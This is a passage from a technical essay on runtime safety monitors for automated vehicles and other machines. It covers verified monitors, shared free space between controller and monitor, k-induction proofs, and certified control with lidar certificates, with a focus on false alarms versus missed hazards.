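| Dry, ice, off the road | 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225 | Off the road |
| Dry, off the road, off the road | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 | Off the road |

The total is 0.55, of which 0.325 comes from cases where the car ends off the road. The risk of this sequence, or trace, is therefore 0.325/0.55, or 59%. The trace "dry, icy" has a risk of only 10%. If a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, the monitor should raise an alarm when the risk is above 25%. For traces of up to three readings, it can do this by waiting for two icy readings in a row.

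The general definition sets two thresholds for a trace's risk. A trace is safe if its risk is below the lower threshold and unsafe if it is above the upper one. A missed alarm is an unsafe trace on which the monitor raises no alarm, and a false alarm is a safe trace on which it raises one. Either response is acceptable for traces between the thresholds. A monitor is correct if it makes neither error on any trace up to a fixed length.

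The method rules out alarms that the readings don't justify, but a driver could still receive many that turn out to be wrong. After the readings "dry, icy, icy", for example, the car is still on the road 41% of the time. An alarm in those cases is false in the ordinary sense, but it counts as correct in the proof because the readings justified it.

### Checking every trace

The monitors in this method are finite automata, which have a fixed number of internal states and move from one to the next with each reading. They need little computation because they look up each move in a table instead of calculating probabilities, but they are hard to check because the number of possible traces is enormous.

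Van der Maas and Junges search for missed alarms using a game in which a player fixes in advance a sequence of readings that would keep the monitor silent. The model then runs at random and restarts whenever it produces a reading that differs from the chosen one. The runs that reach the end are exactly those that match the sequence, so the share of them that ends in danger equals the sequence's risk. If no such sequence has a risk above the upper threshold, the monitor has no missed alarms.

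In the search for false alarms, the player instead chooses only sequences on which the monitor raises an alarm, and tries to make the probability of ending safely too high. Both searches use an existing program called PAYNT, which rules out large groups of choices at once instead of trying each sequence.

The researchers prove that checking a monitor is coNP-complete, which means that no known method is efficient on every model. These are some of the monitors they verified, with the same 30% threshold for safe and unsafe traces:

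| Model | States in the model | States in the monitor | Longest trace (readings) | Number of traces | Check for missed alarms | Check for false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuelling | 132 | 31 | 10 | Up to 10²² | 6 seconds | 6 seconds |
| Two robots, one evading | 385 | 288 | 9 | 10¹⁴ | 80 seconds | 79 seconds |
| Aircraft landing near ground vehicles | 128 | 394 | 10 | 10¹³ | 21 minutes | 8 minutes |
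| Snakes and ladders | 101 | 489 | 16 | Up to 10¹¹ | 24 minutes | 81 minutes |

The check for false alarms covers only traces up to a chosen length, which is a serious limit. For the three-state car, it took a second or less for traces of up to 10 readings and 21 minutes for traces of up to 25. If a sensor gives ten readings a second, a proof for 25 readings covers only two and a half seconds of driving.

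### Learning a monitor from its mistakes

A learning algorithm called L* can build these monitors automatically. It generates queries about individual traces, and a program answers each one by computing the trace's risk. When L* has a monitor that fits all the answers, the verifier searches for a trace with a missed or false alarm. If it finds one, L* uses that trace to revise the monitor, and the search repeats. The process ends when the verifier finds no such trace, which proves that the finished monitor has no missed or false alarms.

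Early attempts contain many errors, and random tests find them faster than the verifier. The program therefore tries up to 200 random traces before each full check.

Random testing alone does not ensure that a monitor catches every hazard. Van der Maas and Junges also learned monitors without the verifier, using up to 100,000 random traces per check. In 6 of 38 cases the resulting monitor missed alarms, although none raised false ones. On one airport model with 88 states, the tested monitor took seven minutes to learn but raised no alarm on at least one trace that meant certain danger. The verified monitor took four hours. Learning with the verifier isn't always slower. For one refuelling model it took 14 seconds, compared with 128 without it.

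### Leaving a grey zone

A grey zone, a range in which the monitor may either sound an alarm or stay silent, makes the proof easier. For the 128-state airport model, learning with a single threshold of 30% took 4.4 hours and produced a monitor with 394 states. A grey zone between 10% and 35% reduced this to 1.7 hours and 156 states. For a 235-state airport model, the program could not learn a monitor with a single threshold within its limits of 24 hours and 15 gigabytes of memory, but it finished in just over five hours with the grey zone.

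This way, the designers only agree not to count some of the monitor's errors, and it gets no better at detecting hazards. In the distance example, they could declare either response acceptable from 10 up to 11 metres, and the 10.5-metre threshold would then pass both tests. The drivers who stop in that band would still receive needless alarms.

Leaving a grey zone around the danger threshold out of the proof can be sensible when danger changes gradually, since an object at 10.3 metres is nearly as threatening as one at 9.9. If crossing the threshold is disastrous, the whole grey zone should lie on the safe side, where the worst outcome is a needless intervention. Even then, the designers should estimate how often the machine will be in the zone, because a proof that excludes most of its operating time is of little use.

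### Uncertain probabilities

The verified monitors depend on known probabilities, which engineers rarely have. In *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026) instead give each probability a range and use the highest risk possible within those ranges. If the true probabilities lie within the ranges, the monitor never reports less risk than one that uses the exact values.

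A cautious monitor may report a much higher risk than the true one. Suppose engineers know only that the chance of sliding off from a dry stretch is between 5% and 30%. The monitor assumes 30% and, with a 25% threshold, raises an alarm at the first icy reading. If the true chance is 10%, the readings don't justify that alarm.

More data narrows the ranges. In most of the researchers' smaller simulations, the cautious monitors ended up with false-alarm rates close to those of a monitor that knew the exact probabilities. Monitors that used a single estimate for each probability were less safe, and in one simulation with two robots, these monitors underestimated the risk on almost half of the traces.

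The ranges don't protect against a model with the wrong states. When Skurka and colleagues withheld some variables of a snakes-and-ladders model from the learner, even the cautious monitor underestimated some risks. A car model that leaves out worn tyres could fail in the same way, even if engineers estimate its probabilities carefully.

### Extra sensors and test signals

A different kind of sensor can also help. On the icy road, a camera that detects the road's edge would distinguish between the two situations in which the car's sensor reads "icy".

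In the distance example, a second sensor with the same half-metre bound removes some of the doubt. If one reads 10.2 and the other 10.8, the object must be between 10.3 and 10.7 metres away, so it is safe. But both sensors may be wrong by the same amount in the same direction, so the gap needed for a guarantee is still one metre. A sensor accurate to 0.1 metres would reduce it to 0.2 metres.

Extra sensors can also reveal that one of them is faulty. *Zonotope-Based Active Exposure of Stealthy Deception Attacks in Sensor-Fusion Systems* (2026) uses trusted sensors to calculate the set of readings an uncompromised sensor could give. It proves that, if the bounds hold, a sensor with a reading outside this set is under attack. The test misses attacks that keep the false readings inside the set. Disagreement between two perception systems is also useful evidence, although it doesn't show which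 one is wrong.

The monitor can sometimes get better evidence by making the machine do something. For example, a broken engine and a healthy one look the same while idling. *Set-based state estimation and fault diagnosis of linear discrete-time descriptor systems* (2020) defines a separating input as a test signal after which no reading could come from both a healthy machine and a faulty one. In the boat, running the engine hard enough to add 4 metres per second instead of 2 would reduce the smallest loss of thrust that the monitor is certain to detect from 25% to 15%, if the errors stay the same size. But in a harbour, a sudden burst of speed would itself be a needless intervention for everyone nearby.

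### Waiting for more readings

Waiting works if the safe and hazardous histories eventually produce different readings. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, compares four imaginary machines that show a normal signal at every step while healthy, and in which the monitor cannot see the fault itself.

| What the machine shows when the fault occurs and afterwards | When an observer can be sure of the fault |
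|---|---|
| The normal signal for two steps, then a different signal for ever | Two steps after the fault |
| The normal signal for ever | Never |
| Nothing at the moment of the fault, then the normal signal for ever | Immediately |
| The normal signal for some unlimited but finite time, then a different signal for ever | Eventually, but with no fixed limit |

The last machine is diagnosable under some definitions. *A Note on Fault Diagnosis Algorithms* (2010) uses a stricter one, which requires every faulty run to become distinguishable from healthy runs within a fixed delay after the fault. This is the right standard for a safety monitor, because without a limit on the delay, the monitor may detect the fault only after a crash.

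Bollig's monitors can output "?" instead of true or false until the readings determine which is correct. The "?" is accurate, but the car still has to either brake or drive on in the meantime.

On the icy road, waiting for one more reading after "dry, icy, icy" would give the monitor much better evidence. The next reading has a 20% chance of being "dry", which would prove that the car is still on the road. Otherwise it is "icy" again, and the risk rises to 87%. But the car keeps moving while the monitor waits, and the overall chance that it has left the road rises from 59% to 69%.

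## Making the controller plan within what the monitor accepts

Waiting for more readings can resolve a monitor's uncertainty, but some false alarms occur because the monitor and the primary controller produce different estimates. Both may detect a parked van, for example, but differ on how much space it takes up. If the controller plans a path through space that the monitor counts as part of the van, the monitor rejects the path even if it is safe.

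In automated driving this disagreement is almost inevitable. Engineers want the monitor to be simpler than the controller so they can trust it more, but simpler perception tends to be less precise. Mehmed, Steiner and Čaušević, in *Formal Verification of an Approach for Systematic False Positive Mitigation*, give the example of a monitor that draws a larger box around an obstacle than the controller does. *Certified Control* argues that a conventional monitor for cars can't be simple enough to verify, tolerant of safe actions and sensitive to hazards all at once. It proposes that the controller supply evidence instead.

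Suppose a parked van sticks out 0.6 metres into a lane 3.5 metres wide, and an automated car 2 metres wide approaches from behind. Measuring from the kerb side of the lane, the controller puts the edge of the van at 0.7 metres and plans to drive in the strip from 1 to 3 metres. This path would clear the van's actual edge by 40 centimetres. But the monitor puts the edge at 1.2 metres, so the path overlaps its estimate of the van's position by 20 centimetres. The monitor rejects the path, and a backup system takes over, which may brake hard in front of following traffic.

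Shrinking the monitor's box would prevent this false alarm, but the monitor can only locate objects to within half a metre, so it would then sometimes accept a path that hits the van.

### Sharing the free space

Mehmed and colleagues leave the monitor's box alone and change what the controller knows. The region around the car that a component judges safe to drive through is its free space. Call the controller's free space C and the monitor's M. The car then repeats four steps:

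1. The monitor works out M from its own sensor data and sends it to the controller.
2. The controller works out C and takes the overlap of the two, C ∩ M.
3. The controller plans a path that stays inside the overlap.
4. The monitor checks whether the path lies entirely inside M. If it does, the car follows it. If not, the monitor blocks it and the backup takes over.

In the example, C runs from 0.7 to 3.5 metres and M from 1.2 to 3.5, so the overlap is 2.3 metres wide. The car fits if it drives in the strip from 1.35 to 3.35 metres. It moves over by 35 centimetres and passes the van with 75 centimetres to spare, without triggering the monitor.

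The overlap is part of M, so every path inside it passes the monitor's check. It is also part of C, so every path inside it avoids everything the controller has detected. A monitor with faulty perception can therefore force the car onto an awkward path, but it can't force the car into an obstacle that the controller has detected. Mehmed and colleagues treat this protection as a key requirement, because without it a fault in the monitor could cause a crash through the new link from monitor to controller.

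Sharing free space can also reduce the harm when the controller misses something. If the monitor detects a cyclist that the controller misses, the space marked free by both excludes her, so the car plans a path around her from the start. In *The Safety Shell*, Hanselaar, Silvas and colleagues (2023) survey designs for automated cars and judge this one likely to be safer than a monitor that can only reject a path and switch to a simple backup. But if both components miss the cyclist, the check accepts a path through her.

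### Proof by k-induction

Mehmed and colleagues also used a computer to prove that their design has no false alarms under stated assumptions. They used k-induction, a way of showing that a property holds at every step, however long the system runs.

Ordinary induction proves a property by showing that it holds at the start and that whenever it holds in one state, it also holds in the next. The second step can fail because of a state the system never reaches. Suppose a pump can be idle, running, purging or flooded, and the rule is that it must never be flooded. It starts idle and alternates between idle and running. Purging would lead to flooding, but nothing leads to purging. The pump therefore never floods, yet ordinary induction can't prove this, because purging satisfies the rule and leads to a state that breaks it.

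With k-induction, the prover may assume that the property has held for k states in a row:

- Base case: the property P holds in every state the system can reach from the start in at most k − 1 steps.
- Induction step: in every run of k steps, if P holds in the first k states, it also holds in the one after them.

For the pump, k = 2 is enough. The base case covers idle and running, and neither is flooded. The induction step would fail only if the pump could pass through two states that aren't flooded and then flood. Only purging leads to flooding, and no state leads to purging, so no such run exists.

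The verified monitors for the icy road were correct only for traces up to a fixed number of readings, but a proof by k-induction has no such limit.

### An ideal car and a real one

Mehmed and colleagues define "no false alarms" by comparing two systems, following a procedure that John Rushby proposed. The ideal system never fails and turns sensor data into a safe path at every step. The real system has three parts that fail independently: the controller, the monitor's perception, and the checker that compares the path with M.

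At any step of the model, the controller may fail and output any path except the correct one. The monitor's perception may likewise fail and produce any free space except the correct one. The researchers assume that a broken checker outputs nothing, so no path gets through. Under their single-failure assumption, at most one of these three parts can be faulty at a time.

They began with the ordinary design, in which the controller never learns M. To prove anything useful about this design, they had to assume that a working monitor accepts every path from a working controller. The proof tool rejected the claim that, under this assumption, either the real car follows the ideal path or the monitor blocks the path and the backup takes over. In its counterexample, the controller had failed and its path differed from the ideal one, but the monitor accepted it anyway. For example, a controller that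 passes the van 20 centimetres further out than it should has made an error without creating any danger. The proof went through once the researchers added this case as a third possible outcome.

Their starting assumption was the real difficulty. Mehmed and colleagues concede that two components with different sensors, algorithms and clocks will hardly ever agree so perfectly, and that false alarms are quite likely as a result. So they changed the model of the controller to one that receives M and outputs a path the monitor also accepts. They could then drop the assumption of perfect agreement and prove their main theorem. As long as the controller works, one of three things happens:

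- The car follows the ideal path.
- The monitor's perception is faulty, and no path gets through.
- The monitor's perception is faulty, and the car follows a different path that the checker accepts.

A false alarm would be a blocked path while the controller and the monitor's perception both work, and the theorem leaves no room for one. The researchers list the combinations they considered:

| Controller | Monitor's perception | Checker | Result |
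|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | Works | Ideal path |
| Unsafe path | Works | Works | No path, so the backup takes over |
| Wrong but safe path | Works | Works | A different path |
| Works | Faulty, leaving nowhere to drive | Works | No path, so the backup takes over |
| Works | Faulty, leaving somewhere to drive | Works | A different path |
| Works | Works | Silent | No path, so the backup takes over |

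The formal model covers every row except the last, for which they argue informally.

An expert in SAL, the modelling language, built the model and the proof in less than a month, and a standard laptop checks the proof in seconds. This is little work for a proof about a self-driving car, partly because the model leaves out most of the car.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem rules out false alarms only while the monitor's perception is free of faults. If the monitor detects a phantom truck blocking the whole road, the overlap contains no way forward and the car stops unnecessarily. This case, the fourth row of the table, is much like the phantom braking that drivers complain about.

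Perception often goes wrong even when nothing is broken. Hanselaar and colleagues cite an analysis of cases where test drivers had to take over from automated cars. Only 14% came from faults, while 69% came from what engineers call functional insufficiencies, where a component works as designed but the design can't handle the situation. For example, a radar may mistake a steel bridge for a truck. If an engineer counts this radar as faulty, the false alarm is consistent with the theorem. Counting it as working means that the car has a working monitor but no path inside the overlap, which the model's assumptions rule out.

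The remaining perception errors could also be frequent. *Safe Perception* (2022) proposes a monitor that checks an automated car's perception, with targets of missing under 0.2% of objects and raising false alarms less than 2% of the time. If the 2% limit applied to each check, a monitor running ten times a second could raise nearly 720 false alarms an hour and still meet the target.

The single-failure assumption also sets aside shared causes, such as low sun that dazzles the controller's camera and the monitor's at the same moment.

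Mehmed and colleagues also claim that a path inside the overlap always exists when both parts work. In the van example, this depends on how crude the monitor is. If its box reached 1.6 metres instead of 1.2, the overlap would be 1.9 metres wide and a 2-metre car wouldn't fit, even though neither component would be broken in any ordinary sense. The car could use the next lane on a wide road, but in a narrow street it would have to wait behind the van until the owner came back. The monitor might never raise an alarm, because a gentle stop is also a path, but the passenger would still be stuck. To make this claim true, engineers would have to limit how much larger than the real object a working monitor's box can be.

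The proof can't help them set that limit because it contains no geometry. "Free space" and "path" are abstract types in the model, with no widths, lanes or speeds. The model's check is also a placeholder that accepts exactly one path for each free space, whereas a real checker would accept any path that fits.

The model leaves out the most interesting part of the method, which is how the controller changes its path to one the monitor accepts. When both components work, the model's controller outputs the path it would have planned from its own free space, on condition that the monitor accepts it. In the example, the monitor doesn't accept that path, so the car has to move over by 35 centimetres, a detour the model doesn't include. The researchers say they turned the assumption that the two components agree into an added function of the controller. Their theorem shows what follows if the controller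 can perform this function, but engineers still have to show that a real planner can.

The two-line set theory argument applies to real roads, whatever the shape of C and M, so it is probably the better reason to trust the method. The computer proof mainly adds a careful account of what happens when something breaks, including the easily overlooked case where the monitor accepts a wrong path.

Both arguments hold only if the controller and the checker use the same M. If the checker's version is a tenth of a second newer, a pedestrian walking towards the planned path at 1.5 metres per second has moved 15 centimetres, and so has the box around her. A path that left her box 10 centimetres of room now cuts into it, and the monitor rejects the path. The checker could use the older version instead, but it would then judge the path by slightly stale data. Alternatively, the controller could leave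 a wider margin. Mehmed and colleagues assume that the car's computers and network coordinate the timing of the exchange.

### Where the caution goes

A sceptic could object that the monitor is as cautious as before, and that the method only replaces unnecessary braking with overly cautious paths. In the researchers' example, the merged free space leaves three of four lanes blocked, so the car moves to the far left lane to get past. A driver who could see room in the middle lanes would find this manoeuvre odd. The researchers accept that such paths may be less comfortable.

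The objection is correct, and it affects how to read "false alarm" in the proof. When the controller changes lanes to satisfy the monitor, no fallback action occurs, so the number of needless interventions can fall to zero while the car still drives as if every van were half a metre wider than it is.

Still, moving the caution into the controller's planning has clear benefits. Sudden braking endangers the people behind, and *Improving Functional Reliability of Near-Field Monitoring for Emergency Braking in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) adds that smooth steering is more convenient for passengers. Even if the car has to stop, knowing M early makes the stop gentler. A car travelling at 15 metres per second can stop for a blocked lane 60 metres ahead by braking at under 2 metres per second squared. If a monitor intervenes only at the last moment, with 14 metres left, the car has to brake at 8.

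If the planner always picks the best path available, the extra caution changes the plan only when the monitor would have rejected the original. This is because a best path in C that already lies inside M is also the best path in the overlap, so the car drives exactly as it would have without the monitor. In most traffic, a detour does less harm than having the original path rejected.

Planning around a phantom obstacle doesn't always prevent disruptive manoeuvres. A lane change brings the car closer to other road users, who may have to adjust to it. If the phantom obstacle flickers in and out of M, the car could start to move over, return and start again. If the obstacle appears only 14 metres ahead, there may be no smooth path, and the car then has to brake hard whether the controller or the backup is in control.

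Detours may also hide the monitor's mistakes. Drivers complain to the manufacturer about sudden braking, but hardly any would report a car that always drifts left at the same empty spot. Engineers would then lose evidence that the monitor is drawing its boxes badly. They could recover it by having the controller also plan a path in C alone and logging each time the two paths differ. Each entry would be a candidate false alarm, although someone would still have to determine which component was right.

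### Evidence from the authors and their rivals

It is hard to find good figures on how many needless interventions this method prevents on real roads. Mehmed's doctoral thesis, *Runtime Monitoring for Safe Automated Driving Systems* (2020), makes the method part of a larger monitor that checks whether a path would hit an obstacle or leave the road. A prototype of that monitor ran on automotive-grade hardware, and the results were promising enough to start an industrial project.

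In *Early Concept Evaluation of a Runtime Monitoring Approach for Safe Automated Driving* (2022), Mehmed and colleagues sorted 5.9 million police-reported accidents in the United States into five types of unsafe driving and estimated how many their monitoring approach would detect. The estimate is useful evidence about missed hazards but provides little evidence about false alarms, because accident records can't show how often the monitor would have flagged safe driving.

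Hanselaar and colleagues, assessing the merged free space from outside, expect it to prevent most of the switches to the car's backup that phantom objects cause, because the controller will already have planned around them. The drawback is that the controller drives more conservatively. They think the design may suit a restricted setting, such as a motorway at limited speed, if engineers trust the controller's planner enough.

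Their own proposal, the Safety Shell, gives the car several complete controllers, each with its own perception and planner. The shell tests every planned path against every controller's perception. If any controller detects danger on the current path, the shell calculates how long it can wait before only emergency braking would avoid the danger, and switches to another controller's path some time before that.

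How long before depends on how gently the other controller should brake. For a car at speed v, the difference between the two braking distances, divided by v, gives

(1/v) × (v²/2a − v²/2b),

where a is the gentle deceleration and b the emergency one. At 20 metres per second, with a = 3.5 and b = 8 metres per second squared, the switch should come about 1.6 seconds before the last safe moment. Until then, a false report has time to disappear by itself. Emergency braking starts only if no controller offers a safe path and the last moment is a few tenths of a second away or less.

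Hanselaar and colleagues simulated the Safety Shell against other designs, including the merged free space. They report that it was at least as safe as the alternatives and interrupted automated driving less. The simulation is probably weak evidence about box sizes, because it gave every design the same perception capabilities. The researchers say this likely overestimates the simplified perception that monitors normally have. If both components draw similar boxes, merging has little mismatch to repair and adds little extra caution.

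### Keeping the two parts independent

Hanselaar and colleagues also warn that merging could lead engineers to develop the controller and the monitor as one intertwined system. Suppose a team improves a controller that always receives M. The controller will do well in tests even if it often fails to detect pedestrians by itself, because M contains them. If the monitor then misses a pedestrian, the controller may miss her too, and the car has lost the independent check that was the reason for having a monitor.

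Independence is already a concern in simpler designs. According to Fraunhofer's *Safetronic 2024*, an industry working group found that the most suitable architectures for highly automated driving combine a controller, a monitor and a fallback, with sufficient independence between subsystems as a key challenge. Steiner, who helped devise the merged free space, listed which connections a monitor may have to the rest of the car as an open research question in one of his talks, according to TrustMotion's *Enabling safe self-driving cars by using monitors*.

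A team could reduce the risk by testing the controller's perception with M switched off and requiring it to meet the standard it would have to meet without a monitor. This costs more, and it works only if the team doesn't relax the standard later.

### Predicting when the monitor will step in

A controller can also account for its monitor when planning without staying strictly within what the monitor accepts. *SHARP* (Hu, Nakamura and Fisac, 2021) studies a car whose monitor takes over whenever a nearby human driver could make a collision unavoidable. As with any worst-case monitor, most of these interventions are unnecessary. An ordinary planner triggers them repeatedly because it doesn't take them into account.

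Their planner estimates how likely the human is to make each move, updates the estimate as it watches the human drive, and works out which of its own plans would probably trigger the monitor. It counts those interventions against a plan when comparing it with others, but doesn't rule out every plan that might cause one. For example, it may accept a small chance of an intervention in return for a quicker overtaking manoeuvre. The monitor still steps in if the human makes the unlikely move that triggers it.

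Hu and colleagues tested this in simulation with recorded paths of human drivers from Waymo, the self-driving car company. The car had to overtake someone on a motorway in 50 runs, and another 50 runs took place at an intersection. They compared the new planner with one that also predicted the human's behaviour and tried to avoid collisions but didn't anticipate the monitor. The new planner performed at least 16% better on average, and in the overtaking runs it also triggered the monitor less often. In one of those runs, it predicted that the human would move to the right, waited behind in the left lane, and overtook when the way was clear.

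Recorded drivers can't react to the simulated car, so the researchers added 50 runs with a simulated driver who could, and the advantage remained. A larger difference from a real road is that the planner is given everyone's exact position, so the controller and the monitor never have different estimates of, for example, a van's size. A car on the road will have both the false alarms that come from cautious prediction, which Hu and colleagues reduce, and those that come from mismatched perception, which Mehmed and colleagues address.

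The merged free space may be harder to use with newer controllers. Some are end-to-end planners, which use one neural network to turn sensor data into a path. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) describes monitors that check such a planner's path against the predicted movement of other road users and hand control to a fallback if the path looks dangerous. This is the same as the original arrangement and has the same false alarms. Mehmed and colleagues say that their proofs carry over easily to a controller that never represents its free space explicitly. In practice, such a network has no C to intersect with M, so its developers would have to give it M as an input and train it to stay inside, or discard any path that leaves M and generate another while there is still time.

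## Making the controller supply evidence that its action is safe

Even when free space is shared, the monitor still relies on its own perception, which can fail. In *Certified Control*, Daniel Jackson and colleagues propose a monitor with no perception of its own. The primary controller has to send evidence that each action is safe, and the monitor only checks the evidence.

Their argument starts from three properties that a driving monitor should have:

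- Verifiable: it is simple enough for engineers to prove it correct or test it exhaustively.
- Tolerant: it intervenes only when the controller's action would be a safety risk, so needless interventions are rare.
- Sensitive: it keeps the car safe in a wide range of typical conditions, so it misses few hazards.

They argue that an ordinary monitor can't be tolerant, sensitive and verifiable all at once. To be both tolerant and sensitive, it has to distinguish dangerous objects from harmless ones in most conditions, which takes sophisticated perception, usually with neural networks. Engineers can't verify these networks because they are too large and nobody can state precisely what their output should be for every image.

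Existing systems fit this pattern. Automatic emergency braking is fairly simple, but it may brake too late to prevent a crash, so it isn't fully sensitive. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal rules for safe driving, can be both tolerant and sensitive, but it relies on the car's full perception system, which is probably too complex to verify.

When a parked van hides a child, no monitor, however complex, can rule out both a false alarm and a missed hazard. Jackson and colleagues claim only that a monitor simple enough to verify will make too many errors of one kind or the other, which is an engineering judgment rather than a theorem.

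### Counting reflections in snow

Their main example is a monitor that uses lidar, a sensor that sends laser pulses and measures how far each one travels before something reflects it. Suppose the sensor gets 1,000 readings from the lane ahead. In heavy snow on an empty road, nearby flakes reflect 150 of the pulses. On a clear day, a motorcycle within the car's stopping distance reflects 80.

A monitor that only counts close reflections can't handle both cases. If it brakes at 50, it brakes for the snow. If it brakes at 200, the car hits the motorcycle. No threshold works, because the harmless snow produces more close readings than the motorcycle does. (Jackson and colleagues use thresholds of 10% and 90%, but they are wrong that the higher one would cause braking in snow. A monitor that waits until 90% of readings are close will hardly ever brake.)

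The monitor could instead identify the snowflakes and ignore them. Jackson and colleagues argue that this would probably make the monitor too complex to verify, while a cruder filter might remove real obstacles along with the snow.

### What the monitor checks

In certified control, the controller filters out the snow. It then sends the monitor a certificate containing the proposed action, selected sensor readings and sometimes an interpretation of them, such as where the lane lines are. The sensor signs its readings cryptographically, so the controller can leave some out but can't alter or invent any.

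Each lidar point is physical evidence that the straight line from the sensor to that point is clear. To keep driving, the controller has to supply enough points to cover a rectangle the size of the lane's cross-section, at the car's stopping distance. The points come in horizontal rows, and the monitor makes three checks:

- Distance: no point is closer than the stopping distance.
- Spread: every row reaches from one edge of the lane to the other, and the rows reach from the bottom of the rectangle to the top.
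- Density: neighbouring points in a row, and neighbouring rows, are no further apart than set limits, and no point is too far above or below its row.

Snowflakes are scattered, so leaving them out creates only small gaps. Leaving out a motorcycle's points creates a large hole, so the certificate fails the density check, while including them makes it fail the distance check. The monitor therefore stops the car even if the controller has mistaken the motorcycle for snow. This works only if the designers set the limits, because a faulty controller that chose its own maximum gap could get any hole accepted.

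The method relies on evidence being harder to find than to check. To find the snow, the controller searches for each point's neighbours and removes points that have unusually few. The monitor only has to go through the remaining points and compare numbers. In an early version it also had to sort them, but Jackson and colleagues moved the sorting to the controller, which left less code to verify.

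Some claims have no evidence that is easy to check. Laser points can show that a lane is clear now, but no set of points can show that nobody will step into it.

Snow is a weaker example of the three-way conflict than it first appears. An ordinary monitor that receives all the lidar points could discard every point closer than the stopping distance and run the spread and density checks on the rest. It would let the vehicle drive through scattered snow and stop it for the motorcycle, without having to identify any snowflakes. In this case, a simple monitor needs a better rule than counting, but not sophisticated perception. Jackson and colleagues write that the essence of their scheme is how it organises the checks, and that the checks themselves are "not especially novel".

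### Confetti and cables

Jackson and colleagues tested the lidar monitor on a one-tenth-scale remote-controlled car. They dropped pieces of paper like confetti in front of it to imitate snow, and the monitor accepted the certificates when there was enough room ahead. This was a test of tolerance. To test sensitivity, they changed the controller so that it wrongly filtered out plastic cables, which stood in for fallen branches. The missing points left holes, and the monitor rejected the certificates. (The paper swaps the two labels, contrary to its own definitions.)

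Both tests show that the design can work, but they don't provide error rates. The first test also depended on suitable filter settings and on snow that was fairly even and not too thick.

The monitor was much shorter than the controller code that produced the certificates:

| Component | Lines of code |
|---|---|
| Monitor | 32 |
| Controller: creating the certificate | 98 |
| Controller: library for finding neighbours | 739 |
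| Controller: numerical library | 1,325 |
| Controller total | 2,162 |

The controller is almost 70 times as long as the monitor, but general-purpose libraries account for 95% of it. The code written for this task is only about three times as long as the monitor. A production car's controller, with its neural networks, would be far more complex than either.

### What the proof covers

The safety argument has two parts. First, Jackson and colleagues proved by hand that the monitor's code performs the checks correctly. The code they verified differed slightly from the code that ran on the car.

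The second part is that a certificate that passes the checks rules out large obstacles. This relies on a lemma. Suppose several points lie in order along a line between a left edge and a right edge. The first point is within a distance δ of the left edge, the last is within δ of the right edge, and neighbouring points are at most δ apart. Then any segment between the edges that is longer than δ contains at least one point, because a segment with no points would fit inside a gap, and no gap is longer than δ.

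An obstacle wider than δ would therefore block at least one of the laser's lines in each row it covers, and the sensor could not have produced that reading. Jackson and colleagues also checked the lemma with Z3, a program that searches for counterexamples, and found none for any number of points from 3 to 99. This check did not cover the step from points on a line to solid objects on a road.

That step contains a small error. According to the paper, the monitor rules out any obstacle that is wide enough and taller than the maximum gap between rows plus the distance a point may stray from its row. The stray distance should count twice, because points in the upper row may be too high while points in the lower row are too low. If rows are 20 centimetres apart and points may stray by 5, an obstacle up to 30 centimetres tall can fit between them, but the paper's limit would be 25. Designers can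 easily correct this by tightening the limits.

A more serious gap is that the laser's lines spread out from a single sensor, so they cover less of the lane close to the car. Lines that cover a lane 3.5 metres wide at a stopping distance of 40 metres cover only about 0.9 metres at 10 metres, which is less than the width of the car. A stationary obstacle would have made the check fail earlier, at 40 metres. But a pedestrian who steps out 10 metres ahead, in line with one of the headlights, may not block any of the lines. To cover this case, the monitor would have to require points across a wider angle.

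### Why the car can still stop needlessly

The proof covers only missed hazards. It shows that if the monitor accepts a certificate, there is no obstacle above a certain size in the region the laser's lines cover. To rule out needless stops, engineers would have to prove that a valid certificate exists whenever the road is clear, and that the controller always finds one in time. Jackson and colleagues prove neither, so their evidence about needless stops comes only from tests.

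A valid certificate may not exist in very heavy snow, because too few pulses get past the flakes. An empty road can cause the same problem, because a pulse that hits nothing within range produces no point. Suppose the lidar is 1.8 metres above a flat road and has a range of 100 metres. Pulses that are more than about 1.1 metres above the road when they cross the rectangle 40 metres ahead won't hit the ground within range. If nothing else reflects them, the top of the rectangle has no points, and the certificate fails. The sensor could also sign readings of no reflection, but these would be weaker evidence, since a very dark object may reflect too little light to detect.

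The controller may fail to find a valid certificate even when one exists. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a bug in the controller could therefore trigger an intervention when the proposed action is safe. They think it is reasonable to stop a car whose software has failed, but admit that this approach is "more problematic when safety interventions are themselves risky".

On a motorway, such interventions are risky. If the controller has to produce ten certificates a second and fails once in 10,000 attempts, it fails 3.6 times an hour. Braking after every failure would be intolerable. Jackson and colleagues suggest combining evidence from several moments, which would let the car continue after a single failure. But the monitor would then have to rely on slightly older readings.

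The lidar certificate can also cause needless stops when everything works. A paper bag may block the same points as a falling rock, and the monitor can't distinguish them because it checks only the size and shape of the gap they leave. Correctly recognising the bag doesn't help the controller get its certificate accepted. The same rule also misses some real obstacles, such as a tall pole narrower than the permitted gap.

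Jackson and colleagues reply that these are limits of this particular certificate. They expect that designers could turn any sound method for detecting more kinds of obstacle into a certificate. This is harder to do with a neural network that recognises bags well but can't produce evidence that a simple program could check.

### Certificates for lane lines

Finding lane lines is a better test of the idea than filtering snow because it usually requires learned perception. Jackson and colleagues built a certificate for openpilot, driver-assistance software that finds lane lines with a neural network. The certificate contains the camera image and the proposed lines. The monitor checks that the lines are parallel, are the right distance apart, and match bright or sharp edges in the image.

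On recordings of real drives, the monitor caught several errors in openpilot's lane detection. It also rejected certificates when cars queuing at traffic lights hid the lane lines or when the paint was too faded. Jackson and colleagues argue that these rejections only show how weak the evidence is, and that self-driving cars may need better road markings, though stopping because of worn paint is still needless from a passenger's point of view.

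Matching the image isn't always enough, because sunlight reflected along a concrete barrier can look like a lane line. A second certificate therefore adds lidar points to show that the lines are on the ground. In a test with one line of tape on the floor and another on a raised platform, the monitor correctly rejected the pair. But it accepted the controller's identification of the ground without evidence, so an error there could still cause a wrong decision. Jackson and colleagues had not verified either lane monitor.

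### Later monitors for learned perception

Other researchers have kept perception in the monitor but made it simple enough to verify. In *Verifiable Obstacle Detection*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that an existing lidar algorithm is certain to detect an obstacle at distance x if the obstacle's height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm's settings. *Perception Simplex* (2022) uses this kind of detector in a monitor that brakes when the car's learned perception misses an obstacle.

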